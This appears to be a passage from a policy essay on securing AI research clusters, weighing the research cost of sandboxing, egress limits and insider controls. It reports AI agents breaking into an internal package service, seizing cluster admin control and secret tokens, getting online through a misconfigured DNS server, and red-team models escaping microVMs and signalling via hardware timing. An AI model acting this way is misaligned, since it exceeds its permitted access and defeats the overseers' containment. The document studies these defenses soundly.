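States still have advantages that an AI model doesn't supply. They can recruit staff, enter buildings, intercept equipment and use legal powers over companies on their territory. RAND also notes that a state has usually paid for its tools already, so one more operation costs it far less than developing an attack from nothing. But a defender can no longer infer much about an attacker's identity from its possession of a zero-day. Anthropic's 2026 documents exclude state attackers with new zero-days from the threats its safeguards are meant to withstand. A criminal group with a capable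 model could use the same kind of flaw, and that exclusion wouldn't cover it. Laboratories that run such models in their own sandboxes therefore have a reason to build independent layers of defense, even if they never expect to hold off a state.

### What the controls still buy

Sandboxing and egress controls on an ordinary research cluster probably won't prevent a top-priority state operation from stealing the model weights. They can slow the operation, make it easier to detect, and limit the routes for getting the weights out.

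The value of extra time depends on how long the intruders can stay hidden. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and the air-gap malware also went undiscovered for years. Under SL4's limit, copying the compressed weights out of the illustrative cluster would take 15 months, which may be less time than a state has. To make the theft take five years, the laboratory would have to limit all outgoing data to 25 GB a year, or about 70 MB a day. A higher limit can still be useful if the model will soon be out of date or the laboratory searches often for intruders.

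An attacker who needs four flaws instead of one has to probe more systems, which makes the attack easier to detect, and risks exposing each flaw by using it. RAND observes that a flaw in widely used software is valuable to a state partly because it can serve many operations, so exposing it in one would jeopardize the others. These risks might protect a minor research model but are unlikely to protect the weights of a leading one, which would be worth several zero-days.

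The laboratory has to detect the intruder's activity without knowing in advance what the attack will look like. One way is to place a fake copy of the weights where no employee has reason to open it, so that any attempt to read it raises an alarm. RAND includes such decoys from SL3 upward, though it reports that many experts think they don't work. Decoys are cheap compared with most of the measures at these levels, and they don't depend on recognizing the flaw the intruder used. But staff must respond to a decoy's alarm as promptly as to any other, and the June alert at OpenAI shows how easily people can explain an alarm away.

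Closing network routes has the most lasting effect, because attackers can't exploit flaws in a route that doesn't exist. A state that cannot get data out over the network needs a drive, a supplier or a member of staff. Each of these takes longer to arrange and puts someone at risk of arrest. Closing routes also shifts the attack toward people, and RAND's experts gave OC5 operations the top score for bribing staff and for placing a candidate in a job. Once a laboratory has closed most of its network routes, controls on privileged insiders are likely to matter more than another network restriction.

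## What each restriction costs research and when to stop adding more

Every restriction on a research cluster takes some time or computing power away from research, but few laboratories publish how much. The best public figures come from OpenAI, which abruptly tightened restrictions on its research clusters in July 2026 and later released some data on what happened to its experiments.

### What to measure

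Blocked jobs are the easiest disruption to count, but the share of blocked requests that staff later approve is more useful. If they approve 95 percent, the rule mostly stops legitimate work, and the laboratory should approve those destinations in advance or provide an internal substitute. If they approve almost none, the rule disrupts little research and may be stopping attacks.

Waiting time should run from when a job fails until it works, because a researcher whose approval arrives at 6 p.m. also loses the evening. The slowest tenth of requests deserves as much attention as the median, because people rarely build a workaround over a ten-minute wait but may after losing three days.

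Stronger sandboxes also use computing power, though usually not much. Amazon specifies that its Firecracker microVMs run pure computation at more than 95 percent of the bare machine's processor speed. gVisor can add more overhead for programs that make many system calls. Monitoring what happens inside the sandbox can use far more computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' reasoning and actions adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the monitored inference, though this varies widely between workloads. If monitored inference took up 30 percent of a cluster, monitoring would take up another 6 percent.

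The hardest effect of a restriction to measure is the experiments nobody attempts. A researcher who expects a refusal doesn't file a request, so the idea never appears in the logs. Surveys help a little, but it is better to introduce a new rule in a random half of the teams and compare what both halves start and finish over the next two months. This delays protection for the other half, so it suits rules that tighten an existing control better than rules that close an open route.

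Restrictions create an extra problem when the jobs train AI agents, because blocking a destination can make a training task impossible. According to OpenAI, on May 8, 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get the files by breaking into the internal package service, one of the few tools it had. A laboratory should check which tasks depend on a destination before blocking it, and repair or remove those tasks.

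### The approval queue

Suppose the illustrative cluster's 400 researchers file 30 access requests a day, and each request takes 4 hours of a researcher's time. The laboratory then loses 120 hours a day. If researchers work 8-hour days, that is the work of 15 people, or 3.75 percent of the laboratory's research time.

Most such requests are probably for software packages and public datasets that many people need. If a well-stocked mirror makes nine in ten requests unnecessary, the daily loss falls to 12 hours, or just under 0.4 percent. The mirror saves researchers a combined 13.5 working days each day, so it would save time overall even if five people worked on it full time. Over a year of 250 working days, the time lost per researcher falls from more than nine days to about one.

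The 4 hours may be too high, since researchers can often do something else while they wait. If they recover half the time, the loss without the mirror is 1.9 percent. But the calculation leaves out experiments that nobody proposed, and it counts only requests from people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in its research organization did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by a person in mid-August. If agents in the illustrative cluster did as much work and requested access as often per workday as people, the 30 daily requests would become 123. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would occupy two to three people full time, and the reviewers would soon stop reading them carefully. With the mirror, there would be about 12 requests a day, which would take two hours to review.

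Reviewing results that leave the cluster can create a longer queue than reviewing software that enters it. In secure environments for health data, researchers analyze patient records, and trained staff check each table or chart before releasing it. If the laboratory did the same, and each of the 400 researchers released two results a day, it would need 17 full-time checkers at ten minutes per check. Staff could review unusual or large files, but short text and small charts would need automatic checks and a limit on their total size.

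### What OpenAI paid

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (July 2025), based on Financial Times reporting, gave the fullest early account of OpenAI's restrictions. It described a "deny-by-default" approach to internet connections and an air gap around parts of the infrastructure. OpenAI had probably adopted default-deny earlier, since it described using it in 2024.

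The article attributes the slowdown in work to another measure, which let only people admitted to a project see its code and data or discuss it. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing," but added that access had since become more selective. Default-deny may have slowed work only a little by comparison, although the article gives no separate figure for it.

The changes after July 2026 were much more disruptive. OpenAI has given exact lengths for the two training pauses but not for most of the other measures.

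| OpenAI's measure | Start | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the container service used for training | July 20, 2026 | Temporary; a limited way to run code returned "fairly quickly" |
| Denying all outbound access from sandboxed research jobs | July 20 | No stated end; by August 26 OpenAI described a controlled set of approved destinations |
| Requiring microVMs for all sandboxed research jobs | July 20 | By August 26, a standing rule for high-risk and untrusted code |
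| Blocking the package service, then removing it | July 20 | Removed from the sandbox environment altogether |
| Pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | By early August | Two weeks |
| Holding the largest planned reinforcement learning run | By August 18 | Still on hold on August 26 |
| Pausing top training again after a second incident | September 20 | 11 days, to October 1 |
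| Ending live web access in all frontier training | Announced October 23 | Until better safeguards exist |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The model often has to run code, so the new sandbox rules heavily disrupted this stage of training. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gave no figure. It had restored one limited route for running code and then reviewed each kind of job separately. Four weeks after the shutdown, a significant number of jobs were still paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

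*Research acceleration* reports the only measured effect of a specific rule. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning jobs OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2 percent. The compute allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline.

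These percentages imply that Astra-class models used about a quarter of that computing before the rule, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent, evidently because researchers found other work for the machines. But an experiment on an older model doesn't fully replace one on Astra, so the laboratory may have lost much more than 2 percent of the research value. The figures also cover only one week and don't measure how much each project mattered.

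OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. Coding agents and a growing supply of computing were pushing the number up at the same time, so the restrictions could still have slowed research. The average might also leave out researchers whose work stopped completely, because they may no longer count as active experimenters.

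### The second pause and the offline web

According to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI model got online on September 20 through a badly configured DNS server during a training run. The incident led OpenAI to pause its top training work until October 1, 11 days later. Laboratories can easily overlook DNS lookups when they decide which network routes to restrict.

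The two pauses add up to 25 days, about a third of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1, although they may not have covered exactly the same training. In the illustrative cluster, a researcher would lose about as many working days to a two-week pause as to a year of the unimproved approval queue. The comparison is rough because people can do other work during a pause. A laboratory that rejects a restriction as too disruptive should still account for the time it would lose if a failure stopped work, even if no weights leave.

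OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes an "offline world" in which models in frontier training now browse and search a stored copy of the web. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models by late October.

A stored copy of web pages is safer than a service that fetches live pages on request. In May, agents used OpenAI's earlier web cache, which could fetch live content, to create a repository on Hugging Face. Requests to a stored copy don't reach outside servers, provided the machine that holds it cannot contact them. The drawbacks for researchers are stale pages, missing sites and tasks that no longer work.

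Testing the new environment was also expensive. OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack it, using hundreds of billions of tokens, according to Constantin. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $1.5 million, which is small compared with the cost of 11 days without top training. The models escaped from some microVMs by chaining flaws together, and passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor and the Linux kernel. It found no easy escape that would evade its monitoring, but expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

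### What Anthropic paid

Anthropic has disclosed less about how its restrictions affected research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had paused training after the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test. Constantin reports that on October 9 Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. This is the longest known delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that smaller-scale research would continue. The six weeks cover both security and alignment work, so they can't be used to estimate how much sandboxing or egress controls delay research. Unless the work overruns, the security part accounts for at most six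 weeks of the planned delay.

### The restrictions from cheapest to dearest

The order below is a judgment for a cluster like the illustrative one. For example, the restriction in the fifth row would hinder research much less at a laboratory whose researchers already have remote sessions. Each row assumes that the restrictions above it are in place.

| Restriction | Main cost | Attackers it newly stops | Attackers it leaves untouched |
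|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and a mirror that delays new releases | A few days' wait for new versions, and a small team | Malicious dependencies in mass campaigns | Packages aimed at one laboratory; insiders |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Engineering work and some failed jobs | Malware that steals keys; outsiders who find keys that careless staff have leaked | Anyone whose job already has the weights open |
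| MicroVMs or gVisor for untrusted code | A few percent of processor time, and moving the jobs | Malicious dependencies that attack the host without a flaw in the sandbox | Insiders; states with a zero-day in the sandbox |
| Default-deny without shared hosts, for jobs and administrators' servers | Under 0.4 percent of research time with a good mirror, 3.75 percent without | Most malware that tries to send data out; mistaken uploads from jobs; broad state campaigns | Insiders who can copy weights to a laptop; privileged insiders |
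| Keeping weights off laptops | Remote sessions and slower debugging | Opportunistic insiders | Privileged insiders |
| Two-party authorization, with logs under separate owners | A second person's time for each sensitive change | A privileged insider acting alone | Two insiders together; a state that controls both accounts |
| A tight outbound cap enforced in hardware | Rebuilding the network so that little traffic crosses the boundary | No one outright, but it delays privileged insiders and states | Thieves of ideas, keys and small models |
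| An isolated network that runs only signed code | New facilities and chips, and research moved inside | Most state operations conducted over the internet | States that recruit staff or tamper with supplies |

The restrictions in the first four rows hinder research only a little if the laboratory builds the mirror before it blocks the internet. If it blocks the internet first, researchers face the full approval queue and start asking for broad exceptions, which may outlast the queue. OpenAI had to block first in July because the package service itself had become the way out. A laboratory that isn't in the middle of an incident can build the mirror first.

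### Where another network rule adds little

Once default-deny is in place, the obvious next step is to shorten the allowlist. Removing a shared host such as GitHub is worth considerable inconvenience. Removing a narrow destination that only one trusted partner controls improves security much less. Neither change stops an insider from copying weights to a laptop or an administrator from opening a new route, so better protection against them has to come from the rules on laptops, permissions and approvals.

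Suppose that shortening the allowlist would take another 1 percent of research time, which in the illustrative cluster is the work of four people. With about the same staff time, the laboratory could keep one person on duty around the clock to answer alarms. That takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four people working 40 hours each. On the cluster's fastest routes, a quick response probably matters more than removing a few entries from the allowlist.

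A laboratory can also compare a rule's costs and benefits in money, if only to expose its assumptions. If each researcher costs $1 million a year including computing, a rule that takes up 1 percent of 400 researchers' time costs $4 million a year. If the laboratory would pay $1 billion to avoid a theft, the rule has to reduce the yearly chance of theft by at least 0.4 percentage points to justify its cost. A rule that leaves an easier route open to the same attacker is unlikely to do that. The $1 billion figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody can reliably price the release of a model that might help someone build a weapon. A higher figure justifies more spending on security, but only on rules that reduce the chance of theft.

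Staff controls also have diminishing returns. Once two-party authorization is working, requiring a third approver further delays every change but adds little protection against someone who controls the approval software. Hardware limits protect better against that attacker, but they depend on guards, searches and vetting.

This order has exceptions. A laboratory that rents its machines may be unable to install its own hardware limit, and may have to either move the weights or accept the risk from the provider's staff. A laboratory whose most valuable secret is a training method should spend the money on dividing up access to that knowledge instead of on a hardware limit.

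### The level the EU code asks for

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes some guidance on when companies may stop adding restrictions. Signatories with the most capable models should set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. Companies may introduce security measures in stages as their models become more capable.

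The code doesn't require a numbered RAND level. Its minimum list of attackers comes closest to SL3, the first level that covers insiders. In the table, that means going at least as far as two-party authorization. A laboratory would struggle to show that it had met that goal if any administrator could copy the weights alone, even if it had excellent sandboxes and a strict allowlist. It would also struggle if its own list of attackers left out every insider with lasting access to the systems that hold the weights.

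It is less clear whether state attackers are included, because the phrase about other expected attackers leaves room for judgment. A company that publicly warns about foreign espionage could hardly claim not to expect it. But expecting an attack doesn't establish how well a laboratory must withstand it, and the code doesn't require SL5.

### Strict rules for the jobs that touch weights

A laboratory can lose less research time by applying the strictest rules only to jobs that need them. Suppose it has 400 researchers, and isolation takes away a quarter of each affected researcher's productive time. If the laboratory isolates everyone, it loses the work of 100 people. If only 40 researchers need direct access to the weights and it isolates only them, it loses the work of 10, or 2.5 percent of the total.

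This works only if few jobs need direct access to the weights. Many jobs on most research clusters use a model, but a safety test or a coding assistant can often send prompts to a separate server and receive only the answers. Fine-tuning and some interpretability work do need the weights or something close to them, though researchers can try many ideas on a small or public model first. The 85 percent substitution at OpenAI suggests a good deal of work can move at short notice, even if some of it becomes less valuable.

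OpenAI divided its jobs in a similar way, but by the risk posed by the code and the model. According to its August technical report, the company bars high-risk and untrusted jobs from direct and indirect internet access and allows them only a cached web service. Other jobs can get live pages through this service after an individual review. Astra and cybersecurity work fall under the strictest rules. A laboratory that wants to protect its model weights also needs to classify jobs by whether they can read those weights. An interpretability job written by a trusted colleague may run low-risk code but still have access to the company's most valuable file.

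The strict group also needs its own machines, administrators and credentials. On July 19, agents that had started in a sandbox gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and obtained access tokens for the service that stored its secrets. An attacker could move from an ordinary job to a restricted one in the same way if both rely on the same administrator accounts. Separate infrastructure also prevents the laboratory from saving money by running jobs labeled "restricted" on the shared cluster. It makes the smaller group more expensive to run, because some machines will stand idle while others have a queue.

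Paperwork slows research less when it applies only to a few large runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A week of writing would add little to a run that takes months. Requiring the same for every short experiment would discourage researchers from running many of them, and would give reviewers too many documents to read properly.

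Small groups of restricted jobs tend to grow because researchers want to use the newest model, which is usually the most sensitive. The laboratory therefore needs a rule for removing restrictions as well as adding them. It has little reason to keep a model in the restricted group once the model's weights are public or anyone can download a better one. The EU code makes a similar exception for models less capable than one whose weights are already public.

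### Whether a laboratory would ever adopt strict isolation

Skeptics argue that no laboratory will accept strict isolation while its competitors work without it. A laboratory that gives up a tenth of its research speed may fall behind before anyone tries to steal from it, and its researchers may leave for one with fewer rules. These skeptics therefore expect that nobody will build a cluster that meets a standard such as the SL5 draft.

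The events of 2026 weaken this argument considerably. OpenAI denied all outbound access from its sandboxed research jobs on the day it linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, and it took all frontier training off the live internet within 95 days. Anthropic restricted its internal evaluations in October and delayed its next model in November, though no incident forced it to. Both companies accepted serious delays during intense competition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, still lists sandboxed environments as the way it contains models during research, so the company hadn't dropped the approach after training resumed.

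These examples don't yet provide the isolation the SL5 draft describes. Taking a job off the internet is much easier than placing the weights in an air-gapped building. OpenAI also describes its offline rule as temporary, and Constantin reports that the company can't fully isolate training yet because tests need some outside connections to run and to be monitored. Most of the examples followed an embarrassing failure, and Fortune noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety. Their motives could weaken after they go public.

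The SL5 Task Force partly answers the skeptics by asking only that laboratories be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A laboratory would pay for the preparations early but keep its research speed until it judged the danger great enough. This is expensive but much easier to accept than adopting SL5 now, and competitors can't gain much from a restriction that isn't yet in force.

Six months is plausible for moving the software but unproven for the rest of the move to SL5. The closest test is OpenAI's recovery from its July shutdown. More than five weeks later, the company described some jobs as "slowly resuming," even though it had reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment. Those jobs only had to move to stronger sandboxes with fewer connections. SL5 would also require signed code, new ways to bring in data, physical transfers and vetted staff. If any of these needed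 a new chip or a new government clearance, six months would probably not be enough.

Before a laboratory relies on an isolated network, it can test how much the network hinders research. It could move one project that uses real weights onto a prototype for a month, keep the usual deadlines, and record the blocked jobs, the waiting time and the work that researchers gave up. A second project could move six months later to check whether fixes had helped. If the first team can't do its work at all, the laboratory will find out while it can still redesign the building.
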